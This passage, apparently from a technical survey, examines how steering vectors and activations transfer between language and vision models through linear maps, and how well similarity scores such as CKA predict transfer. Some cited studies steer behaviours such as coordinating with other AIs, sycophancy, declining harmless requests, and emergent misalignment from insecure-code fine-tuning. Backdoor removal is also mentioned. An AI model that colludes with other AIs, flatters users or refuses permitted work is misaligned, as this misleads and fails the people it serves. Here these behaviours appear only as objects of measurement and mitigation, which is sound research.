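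Bello and colleagues' test is also lenient. They gave Gemma-2-9B questions with two possible answers and scored each response by the difference between the two answers' logits (the model's outputs before the softmax). They steered the model with its native vector, then with one transferred from Gemma-2-2B, and correlated the two sets of scores across questions. The correlation was high for most tasks, but it could be high even if the transferred vector did nothing. Suppose the unsteered scores on three questions are −4, 0 and 5, and the native vector raises each by 2. A transferred vector with no effect leaves the scores unchanged, and the correlation is still 1. Bello and colleagues also found a low mean squared error between the two sets of scores, which is better evidence if the native vector has a strong effect.

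The transferred vectors also include the map's offset, although the offset should cancel. This adds the same component to every transferred vector, whatever the concept. Sending a random source vector through the same map would show how much effect that component has by itself, but the main experiments do not include this control.

#### When the transferred vector is a copy of the native one

Huang and colleagues found that transferred vectors closely matched native ones. The first four rows below give the average probability of the answer that shows the concept, and the last row gives a language model's rating from 0 to 10.

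| Target and concept | Unsteered | Native vector | Vectors from the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, coordinating with other AIs | 30.1% | 75.2% | 73.1%, 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1, coordinating with other AIs | 20.1% | 32.4% | 33.2%, 31.4% |
| Llama-2, sycophancy | 69.2% | 70.1% | 70.0%, 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1, hallucination | 33.3% | 32.8% | 32.7%, 33.0% |
| Qwen2, happiness | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.3, 7.7 |

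The match holds even where the native vector has almost no effect. This may be because Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts that define the concept's vector. If there are fewer texts than units in the source layer, least squares can usually fit them exactly, so each text's source activation maps onto the target's own activation for that text. The difference between the mapped class means then equals the difference between the target's own class means, which is the native vector. These models' layers have 3,584 or 4,096 units, and datasets of this kind usually have fewer texts.

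Huang and colleagues report that a map fitted on one concept's texts can also transfer the vector for another concept. This is more informative than testing the map on the same concept, because the map cannot simply reproduce the native vector from the examples it was fitted on.

### Word vectors from the Jacobian lens

Murphy and Brostow tested transfer with a different kind of steering vector that promotes a single word. They computed these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how small changes at a given layer affect the model's output, averaged over ordinary text, so it needs no examples of a concept.

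Let $a_p$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and $z_q$ the final activation at position $q$. The average effect of the first on the second is the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{q\ge p}\frac{\partial z_q}{\partial a_p}\Big],$$

where the sum covers the same position and all later ones, and the average is over positions and texts. The output layer scores each word $t$ by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector $u_t$. With vectors written as columns, the word's vector at layer $\ell$ is

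$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t .$$

Suppose $J_\ell$ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and $u_t$ is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) at layer $\ell$ changes the final activation by (2, 1), which raises the word's score by 3. This increase equals the dot product of (1, 0) with the word vector $v_t=(3,1)$. Among small pushes of equal length, the one along $v_t$ raises the word's score the most on average.

A word vector is a gradient, so it changes with the coordinate system the way a probe does. Murphy and Brostow therefore fit their maps on pairs of word vectors instead of pairs of activations.

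#### Between language models

One experiment used 17 language models from five families, which gave 56 ordered pairs of models that were similar in size but from different families. For each pair, a rotation was fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others. Each rotated vector was added to the target model's activations, and its effect was compared with that of the target's own vector for the same word.

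The comparison covers side effects as well as the intended word. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The table gives the rank correlation between the side effects of the mapped and native vectors on 2,499 other words:

| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Whiten-rotate-recolour | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
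| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

Murphy and Brostow summarise this by saying that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering capability of the best linear map, ridge. The figure is a ratio of rank correlations, 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for ridge, so it does not mean that the rotated vectors were 92% as strong. In late layers, both maps raised the intended word's log-probability by 17.6 nats, compared with 17.3 for the native vector. In middle layers, the intended word ranked first among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time with the rotation, 91.7% with ridge and 98.2% with the native vector.

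These steering vectors are very strong, about as long as a typical activation, and an increase of 17.6 nats multiplies a word's probability by roughly 40 million. The test shows that the direction is right, but not that the steered model can still write fluent text.

#### Maps fitted on embeddings alone

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models with a least-squares map fitted only on the two models' token embeddings. Fitting this map requires no text or stored activations, but the map cannot adjust to changes in the coordinates from layer to layer.

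In a related test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a ridge map on the output vectors $u_t$ and steered with the mapped output vectors themselves. The correlation of side effects was 0.68 in both middle and late layers, but only 0.44 to 0.48 at 20–33% of the model's depth, where maps fitted on word vectors still reached about 0.85. This tests the method of Lee, Weber and colleagues only indirectly, because their steering vectors were not output vectors, but it suggests that an embedding map is a reasonable low-compute option for later layers and a poor one for early layers.

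#### Into models that process images

The same approach worked to some extent on three kinds of image model. In each case, Murphy and Brostow fitted the map on some words or class names and tested it on others.

| Target and measure | Rotation | Ridge | Native vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL: names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL: draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers: rise in the class score, in nats | 3.1 | 3.7 | 13.5 |
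| Language models steered by ImageNet classifiers: rise in the word's score, in nats | 3.1 | 3.7 | 15.7 |

Murphy and Brostow subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. They rotated the result and added it to the image patches of a dog photo in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen3-VL then answered that the photo showed an elephant. When the image showed a dog in each half and they steered only one half, the answer changed for only that half in 92% of tests. Part of the effect is a general bias towards the new word, since the same kind of steering made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images.

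Murphy and Brostow steered the text encoders of SDXL, a text-to-image model. Vectors transferred by rotation succeeded 62% as often as native vectors. Rotated GloVe vectors, which come only from counts of which words occur together, still succeeded 43% of the time. Much of the transfer may therefore rely on relations between words that simple text statistics capture.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, so their agreement with language models is not very surprising. The ImageNet classifiers are a harder test because they learned only to assign photographs to 1,000 numbered classes. Murphy and Brostow paired 19 of them with 23 language models. The rotated vectors worked in the intended direction in all 437 pairs, whether transferred from the language model to the classifier or the reverse, while a rotation fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

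When vectors from language models steered classifiers, the effect was only 23% as large as with the classifiers' native vectors. In the other direction, it was 20%. In the classifiers, about two thirds of the rise in the intended class also appeared in closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. So the rotation transfers the general kind of object fairly reliably, but the exact object much less reliably.

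The Jacobian lens does not seem essential here. Rotating ordinary activations kept larger shares of the native effect, 26% and 44%, but the native vectors were weaker, so the transferred effects were about 2.5 and 3.0 nats, slightly below the 3.1 from word vectors.

#### Where the alignment fails

Vision models without a built-in classifier did not align with language models in this way. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels, so Murphy and Brostow attached a linear classifier to each and computed vectors for its classes. The neighbourhoods of these vectors matched those in language models less closely than when the vision layers had random weights (0.140 against 0.174), and the match worsened as the models grew. The image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP2 lost their alignment once the part explained by their text encoders was removed.

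Murphy and Brostow's own video results suggest that they are too strict in concluding that a model must be trained end to end towards a meaningful output. Like the DINO models, V-JEPA 2 learns without labels, and its developers trained a classifier on top without changing the encoder. A rotation still transferred action vectors between V-JEPA 2 and two video classifiers trained with labels, about as well as ridge regression did. V-JEPA 2's classifier has four attention layers, so the classifier's depth may matter more than whether labels influenced the encoder. The comparison with the DINO models is not exact, because they were matched with language models and V-JEPA 2 with other video models.

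### Maps that fail outside their domain

A map can work well on one kind of text and fail on another. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted ridge maps for 20 pairs of models on questions from either TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, or GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The TruthfulQA maps had an average $R^2$ of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on the maths problems. The maths maps scored 0.26 on maths and −1.73 on TruthfulQA, and the failure occurred in all 20 pairs.

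A steering vector can transfer correctly even if the map's $R^2$ on a new domain is negative. $R^2$ compares the map's errors with the spread of activations around the new domain's mean. A map could predict every difference between maths problems perfectly but miss their mean by twice that spread, and its $R^2$ would be $1-4=-3$. It would still transfer a steering vector correctly, because a constant error cancels in differences between activations.

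Narrow maps transfer vectors badly in practice. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong and colleagues (the same three researchers and two others) varied the fitting data and measured three kinds of transfer. One test used steering, with a direction that makes a model decline harmless requests. The other two did not, and instead used transferred directions to choose answers on TruthfulQA and to classify film reviews.

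| Fitting data | Steering, share of native effect | TruthfulQA, share of native gain | Sentiment accuracy (native 89.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Questions from nine domains | 54% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus prompts from the task's own datasets | 102% | 98% | 89.6% |

Random directions had at most 1% of the native steering effect. The added prompts had no labels from the target model. Prompts from other datasets gave most of the benefit for steering and sentiment but only about a quarter of it for TruthfulQA, so fitting on closely related prompts matters more for some directions than for others.

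Coverage matters because ridge regression shrinks the map along directions in which the fitting data vary little. Suppose two models have identical coordinates, the penalty $\lambda$ is 1, and the squared activations in the fitting data sum to 99 along the first axis and 1/9 along the second. Ridge then multiplies the first coordinate by 0.99 and the second by 0.1. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (0.99, 0.1), which points 39° away from the correct direction, and rescaling it to its original length does not correct this error.

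The format of the fitting data matters as well as its topic. The general fitting data included 600 questions from ARC, a science exam, but without possible answers. The direction for choosing ARC answers, which is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, kept only 16% of its native gain. Adding unlabelled question–answer pairs to the fitting data raised this to 88%. Poor coverage could also explain why Chen and colleagues transferred vectors for common languages much more successfully than vectors for rare ones.

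*Thinking in Different Spaces* interprets the failures as evidence that different kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of activation space. The later study found that a single linear map fitted on nine domains did almost as well, on average, as nine specialised maps (an $R^2$ of 0.47 against 0.48), but a map fitted on eight domains had an $R^2$ of −0.62 on the ninth. This suggests that a linear map can work across many domains, but only those it was fitted on.

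#### A conflicting result about rotations

*Thinking in Different Spaces* also found that rotations failed even within a domain, with an average $R^2$ of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on maths. The two studies fitted different vectors and measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Murphy and Brostow. The failed rotations had no scale factor, and a rotation without one can have a negative $R^2$ even when it gets the directions right, as the rotation from B to A did in the four-input example.

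Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee attribute the failure partly to a rotation's lack of scale and offset. Neither affects the direction of a steering vector, and its length is set separately, so their result is weak evidence against using rotations for steering. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors transferred by a rotation scored an average of 5.6 points below native ones on a measure of how faithfully they steered.

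### Signs of a failed transfer

#### A random direction works as well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code. The models then inserted code into answers to many questions unrelated to programming. For each model, Syed computed a direction from the difference between activations with and without the fine-tuning, and subtracted it to reduce the unwanted code.

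When the direction came from the same model, this removed code from 21–51 of 115 responses. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length did almost nothing. Transferred directions also had large effects in six of the 12 ordered pairs. The direction from Qwen lowered the number of Llama responses containing code from 79 to 33, a drop 90% as large as the one from Llama's native direction. But in all six pairs, random directions, directions at right angles to the transferred one, or both had comparable effects, so the large effects alone don't show that the transfer succeeded.

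Syed suggests that the target models are sensitive to disturbance in general. Vector length may also have contributed. Syed did not scale the vectors to a common length, so a transferred vector and its random controls could have been much longer than the native vector. The small fitting set of 115 prompts probably made the maps worse too.

Tests that remove a behaviour, including backdoor removal, need a random-vector control more than tests that produce a specific new behaviour. Many kinds of disturbance can stop a model from inserting code, but adding a random vector is very unlikely to make it answer in French.

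#### The text breaks down

Steering can appear to succeed because it has made the model's output useless. Armstrong and colleagues count a response as broken if it has fewer than three words or if fewer than 30% of its words are distinct. On average, at most 0.4% of responses steered by transferred directions were broken. One native intervention in Gemma-2-27B made every response repetitive, but an automated judge still counted 91% of them as showing the intended behaviour.

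A word count can detect repetition but not fluent nonsense or wrong answers. Sadeghi and Becker partly addressed this by comparing vectors at strengths that had equal side effects on neutral text. In that comparison, transferred vectors for truthfulness and sentiment kept 44–93% of the native vectors' effect. That range is probably a better guide to ordinary steering than the near-perfect results from tests at a single strength, although fitting with better data might raise it.

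#### The strength was chosen on the test data

The best steering strength differs between models and between maps. In Qwen3-VL, ridge beat the rotation by 85% to 72% at one strength. At a higher strength, ridge's success rate fell and the rotation's rose to 87%. Murphy and Brostow chose each strength using object classes that were not in the test. Choosing it on the test questions makes a method look better than it is.

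*Thinking in Different Spaces* tested transfer on questions that the source model answered correctly and the target model did not. It mapped the source's activation into the target's space, then used it to replace the target's own activation or blended the two. This corrected an average of about 25% of the answers on both TruthfulQA and the maths problems. But each model pair's figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, chosen and measured on the same questions. If each combination had a 10% chance of correcting any given answer, the best of 128 independent combinations would correct about 18 out of 100. The real combinations overlap, so the inflation would be smaller, but the main results include no control that uses the activation from a different question.

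Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, tested all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), transferred directions succeeded 71.0% of the time at the best strength for each pair, compared with 68.0% for native directions and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between transferred and native directions was not statistically significant ($p=0.14$), but this is poor evidence that transfer matches native steering, because the native directions were barely better than the baseline.

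Agarwal also reported that transfer gets worse in models with fewer than about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues did not find this. When the fitting data included relevant prompts, transferred vectors produced 97% and 102% of the native steering effect in their two smallest targets, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. They chose the steering strength for each target using only its native direction, then used that strength for every transferred direction and control. This avoids choosing a strength that favours the transferred vector, but a full comparison would test several strengths.

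## Whether a similarity score predicts successful transfer

A similarity score that predicted successful transfer would save the work of fitting a map and testing what it transfers. Theory supports predicting success from a high score only when the score is nearly perfect and the measure suits the kind of map used. In the few experiments that checked, common measures such as CKA predicted transfer poorly.

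### A bound on stitching error

Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a limit on how badly a stitched network can perform. Let $E_B$ be the target's own mean squared error on its task, and let $D$ be the mean squared error of the best linear map from A's activations to B's. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which B's later layers can magnify a difference between two activations. The error of the best linear stitch is then at most

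$$E_B+\kappa^2D+2\kappa\sqrt{D\,E_B}=\big(\sqrt{E_B}+\kappa\sqrt{D}\big)^2 .$$

The mapped activations differ from B's real ones by a typical distance of $\sqrt D$. B's later layers magnify this difference by at most $\kappa$, so it adds at most $\kappa\sqrt D$ to B's own typical error of $\sqrt{E_B}$. If $E_B=0.04$, $D=0.01$ and $\kappa=2$, the stitched error is at most $(0.2+0.2)^2=0.16$. If $\kappa=20$, the limit is 4.84, which guarantees very little.

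The theorem assumes a linear stitch, a finite $\kappa$ and squared error as the task's loss, so it doesn't directly cover language models, which train on log loss. A small $D$ limits the stitching error, but a stitched network can also do well with a large $D$ if B's later layers are insensitive to the directions that the map gets wrong.

Insulla and colleagues present this as a bound in terms of kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA. However, $D$ is a regression error, and CKA doesn't determine it. When the activations are centred, $D$ equals B's total variance times $1-R^2$. In the four-input example, the stretched copy had a CKA of only 0.78, but a linear map recovers it exactly, so $D$ is zero.

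Transfer can also fail when the similarity score is high. Suppose models A and B share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has ten directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. Their CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}010\approx 0.999$. If B's later layers rely on its ten small directions, a stitch from A will fail, because A contains none of that information.

### Which maps, and in which direction

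Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that similarity is defined only relative to a set of allowed maps. Usable information measures how much a representation can reduce the uncertainty of predictors from a chosen family, such as all linear predictors. For comparing two models, this leads to the $R^2$ of the best map in the family. A larger family cannot lower this $R^2$, so two models may look different under rotations and the same under affine maps.

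One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. In the fully connected networks, CKA closely followed the fit of a rotation with uniform scaling ($R^2=0.94$ between the two measures), as did RSA (0.91), while SVCCA followed it less closely (0.65). A CKA score is therefore best read as an estimate of how well a scaled rotation would fit, and is a weaker guide to how well an affine map would fit.

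CKA is also the same in both directions, but transfer often works in only one. Suppose B keeps only the first coordinate of each of the four inputs. A linear map from A to B is then perfect, but the best linear map back explains only half of A's variance, and CKA is 0.71 either way. The same asymmetry occurs within a single network, where a layer's input always determines its output but the output may not determine the input. Stitching accuracy in the experiments often differed a lot between the two directions, so Almudévar and Ortega recommend testing both and reporting the worse result.

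As the $R^2$ of the map approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the target's accuracy also approached 1. But many pairs with a low $R^2$ kept that much accuracy too, so a low score did not predict failure.

Successful transfer also depends on the difficulty of the task. Almudévar and Ortega tested the same networks on the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image set and on the 20 broader groups that contain them. Stitched networks almost always kept more of the target's accuracy on the broad groups. Success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that transfer will work on a harder one. All these models were image classifiers without attention layers, and each comparison used only one type of architecture.

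### Shared geometry without shared coordinates

Two sets of activations can have the same neighbours and distances but lie along different directions. Suppose a bilingual model represents "sunny" as (1, 0, 0, 0) and "rainy" as (0, 1, 0, 0), but their French translations as (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The two words are equally far apart in both languages. The probe (1, −1, 0, 0) separates the English words, with scores of 1 and −1, but gives both French words a score of 0.

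In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that training can produce this situation. They generated pairs of artificial languages from grammars that share their abstract upper levels but have different vocabularies and low-level rules. Transformers trained on both languages gave a sentence and its translation similar neighbours, especially in the middle layers. Two transformers that each learned only one of the languages did too.

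One experiment tested for shared coordinates by training a linear probe on one language to detect part of the shared structure, then applying it to the other language in the same model. When the model's training data contained no mixed-language sentences, more data made the two languages' geometry more similar, but the probe never transferred well. With mixed sentences, it did transfer, given enough data. The amount needed was inversely proportional to the share of mixed content, so a tenth of the mixing required about ten times the data.

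Separately trained models have no common coordinates, so a probe trained on one should fail on another without a map, however high the similarity score. A fitted map can fix this if the two models' activations contain the same information and the map is flexible enough to relate them. In the weather example, swapping the first two coordinates with the last two is enough. No map can restore a distinction missing from the source model's activations, and a rotation cannot help if the distances between inputs differ across the two models. A map can also fit the activations well without preserving how the model uses them. For example, inputs that are neighbours in DINOv2's activations tend to be neighbours in those of language models, but DINOv2's Jacobian-based class vectors did not align with the language models' vectors.

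### Monolingual models, scored and then tested

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested a similarity score, a map and a causal effect on the same nine small language models, each with 125 million parameters and trained on a different language. On one set of translated sentences, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78, compared with 0.17 after shuffling the sentences.

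They then fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table gives averages over the 36 pairs of languages:

| Map | Correct translation ranked first | Mean squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

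The rotation made useless activations useful, but CKA stayed the same because it ignores rotations. The affine map had the lowest error but was worse than the rotation at finding the translation, so even two tests of the same maps can rank them differently.

For the causal test, Zhou and colleagues ran the English model on a prompt such as "The capital of Italy is" and took its activations at the country name. They rotated these activations and inserted them into the German model at the word "Frankreich" in "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist", over a range of layers. They counted an insertion as a success if it raised the probability of Rome.

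Across five target languages, the rotated activations succeeded in 66–85% of cases. The native baseline, which used the target model's own activations for the other country, succeeded in 76–98%. Random activations with the same mean and covariance succeeded about half the time, and English activations inserted without a map did worse. The result is more impressive because the rotation was fitted on whole sentences, not on country names or capitals.

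Zhou and colleagues say that the rotation "flips" the prediction in most cases, but their measure counts even a tiny increase in the other capital's probability as a success. The chance level is also not always 50%. When they asked for a country's continent, random activations succeeded only 5% of the time, compared with 53% for the rotation.

The affine map failed the causal test. It raised the probabilities of both capitals, often favouring the original one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to activations that had become too large. The map may have extrapolated badly from whole sentences to single words. A rotation cannot enlarge activations because it preserves their lengths.

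The study shows that high similarity and causal transfer can occur together, but it barely tests whether one predicts the other. English had a CKA of 0.82 to 0.86 with all five target languages, which is too narrow a range to explain much of the variation in success.

### Injecting activations into a different model

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) studied four models from different developers. Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B are decoder-only models, which read text from left to right. The fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that reads in both directions.

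The two similarity scores gave opposite results for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5. mKNN in the middle layers was higher for the trained models (0.18–0.30) than for untrained copies (0.05–0.06), but CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few very large coordinates in the trained models. Using only 24 word pairs probably contributed too, because chance CKA can be very high with so few inputs.

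A small network then mapped middle-layer activations between models. For the causal test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the mapped activation for a question into the target model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and had the model write 25 tokens. The test succeeded if the target model's representation of this text was closer to its representation of the source question than to its representations of 19 other questions. As a control, he inserted the activation for a wrong question.

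| Source and target | Retrieval among 20 questions | Causal test | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% (chance) | Not tested | Not tested |

An above-chance mKNN score did not guarantee successful retrieval, and successful retrieval did not guarantee a causal effect. Even in the successful cases, the output was only loosely related to the original prompt. For example, when given the activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

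The one positive result is fragile. It comes from seven successes in 30 trials ($p=0.047$ after correction), and the trials were not independent because they used each of ten questions three times.

The failures are also hard to interpret because Cárdenas Piepereit did not insert Mistral's own activations for the same questions, which would have shown whether the procedure can work in Mistral at all. He replaced one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing one layer at the last token had almost no effect even *within* a model, so they replaced several layers at the country's name instead. He concludes that transfer depends on architecture, but Phi-3 and Mistral are both decoder-only models and also differ in size and instruction tuning, so the cause is unclear.

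### Using similarity to choose where to stitch

Similarity scores have a more modest use in choosing where to stitch two networks together. Joining a small model's early layers to a larger model's late ones gives a network of intermediate size, and there may be hundreds of places to join them. *ReStNet* (2025), a method for adapting networks to small devices, uses CKA to compare candidate layers.

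Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *KLAS*, tested how well such scores work. They train a linear classifier after each block of both models and compare the class probabilities. Their score for joining block $i$ of A to the blocks after $j$ in B is

$$\Gamma(i,j)=\frac{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^A\,\|\,p_j^B\big)}{\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j^B\,\|\,p_{j+1}^B\big)},$$

with both divergences averaged over images. The numerator measures how much the two models' classifications differ at the join. The denominator measures how much B's next block changes the classification, on the theory that a block that does a lot of work can also correct a mismatch. A low score should mean a good stitch.

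For three sizes of the Swin image transformer, they correlated each score with the accuracy that the stitched network lost relative to the target:

| Score | Correlation with lost accuracy |
|---|---|
| $\Gamma$ | 0.84 |
| $\Gamma$, with classifiers trained on shuffled labels | 0.19 |
| CKA | 0.28 |
| CKA computed within each class, then averaged | 0.51 |
| Mean squared difference between activations | 0.42 |

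The CKA figures presumably have their sign reversed, since higher similarity should mean a smaller loss. Sanyal and colleagues report that Csiszárik and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between the accuracy of stitched networks and common similarity scores.

The shuffled-label result suggests that $\Gamma$ works because it measures task-relevant information. But $\Gamma$ may also partly track how much of the larger model a stitched network uses. Networks that use more of it tend to be more accurate anyway, which could explain part of the 0.84 correlation. Correlations among networks of equal size would be more convincing.

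These networks were also fine-tuned for 50 epochs after stitching, so the score predicts how well they perform after fine-tuning, not whether the stitches work with frozen weights. Choosing stitches by the score improved ImageNet accuracy by at most 1.21 percentage points over a simple rule at equal computation.

### Five tests and what each one supports

Because a score alone supports so little, a claim of successful transfer should rest on the test that matches it:

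| Test | Result that counts as a pass | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Clearly above the score for shuffled pairs | The models agree, more than chance, on which of these inputs are alike |
| Held-out prediction | The map explains variance on new texts, and a map fitted on shuffled pairs explains none | This kind of map can predict part of the target's activations on this kind of text |
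| Retrieval | The mapped activation is closest to the target's activation for the same input | The map preserves enough to identify an input among this many candidates |
| Unchanged outputs | The target's predictions stay nearly the same when it runs on mapped activations | The map preserves what the target's later layers need for these inputs |
| Intended behavioural effect | The transferred vector or feature produces the specific change, close to the native baseline and well above random controls | This component transfers between these two models for this behaviour |

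The last test for a probe is whether it correctly classifies new labelled examples in the target. The fourth test can still mislead if one cue substitutes for another, as colour did for digit shape in the stitching experiments.

The claims get stronger down the table, but passing one test doesn't imply passing those above it. For example, a steering vector can work even if the map's held-out $R^2$ is negative. So a low similarity score is no reason to give up on a transfer. Once you have the paired activations, fitting a linear map and testing it on held-out texts takes little extra work and gives more relevant evidence than the score does.
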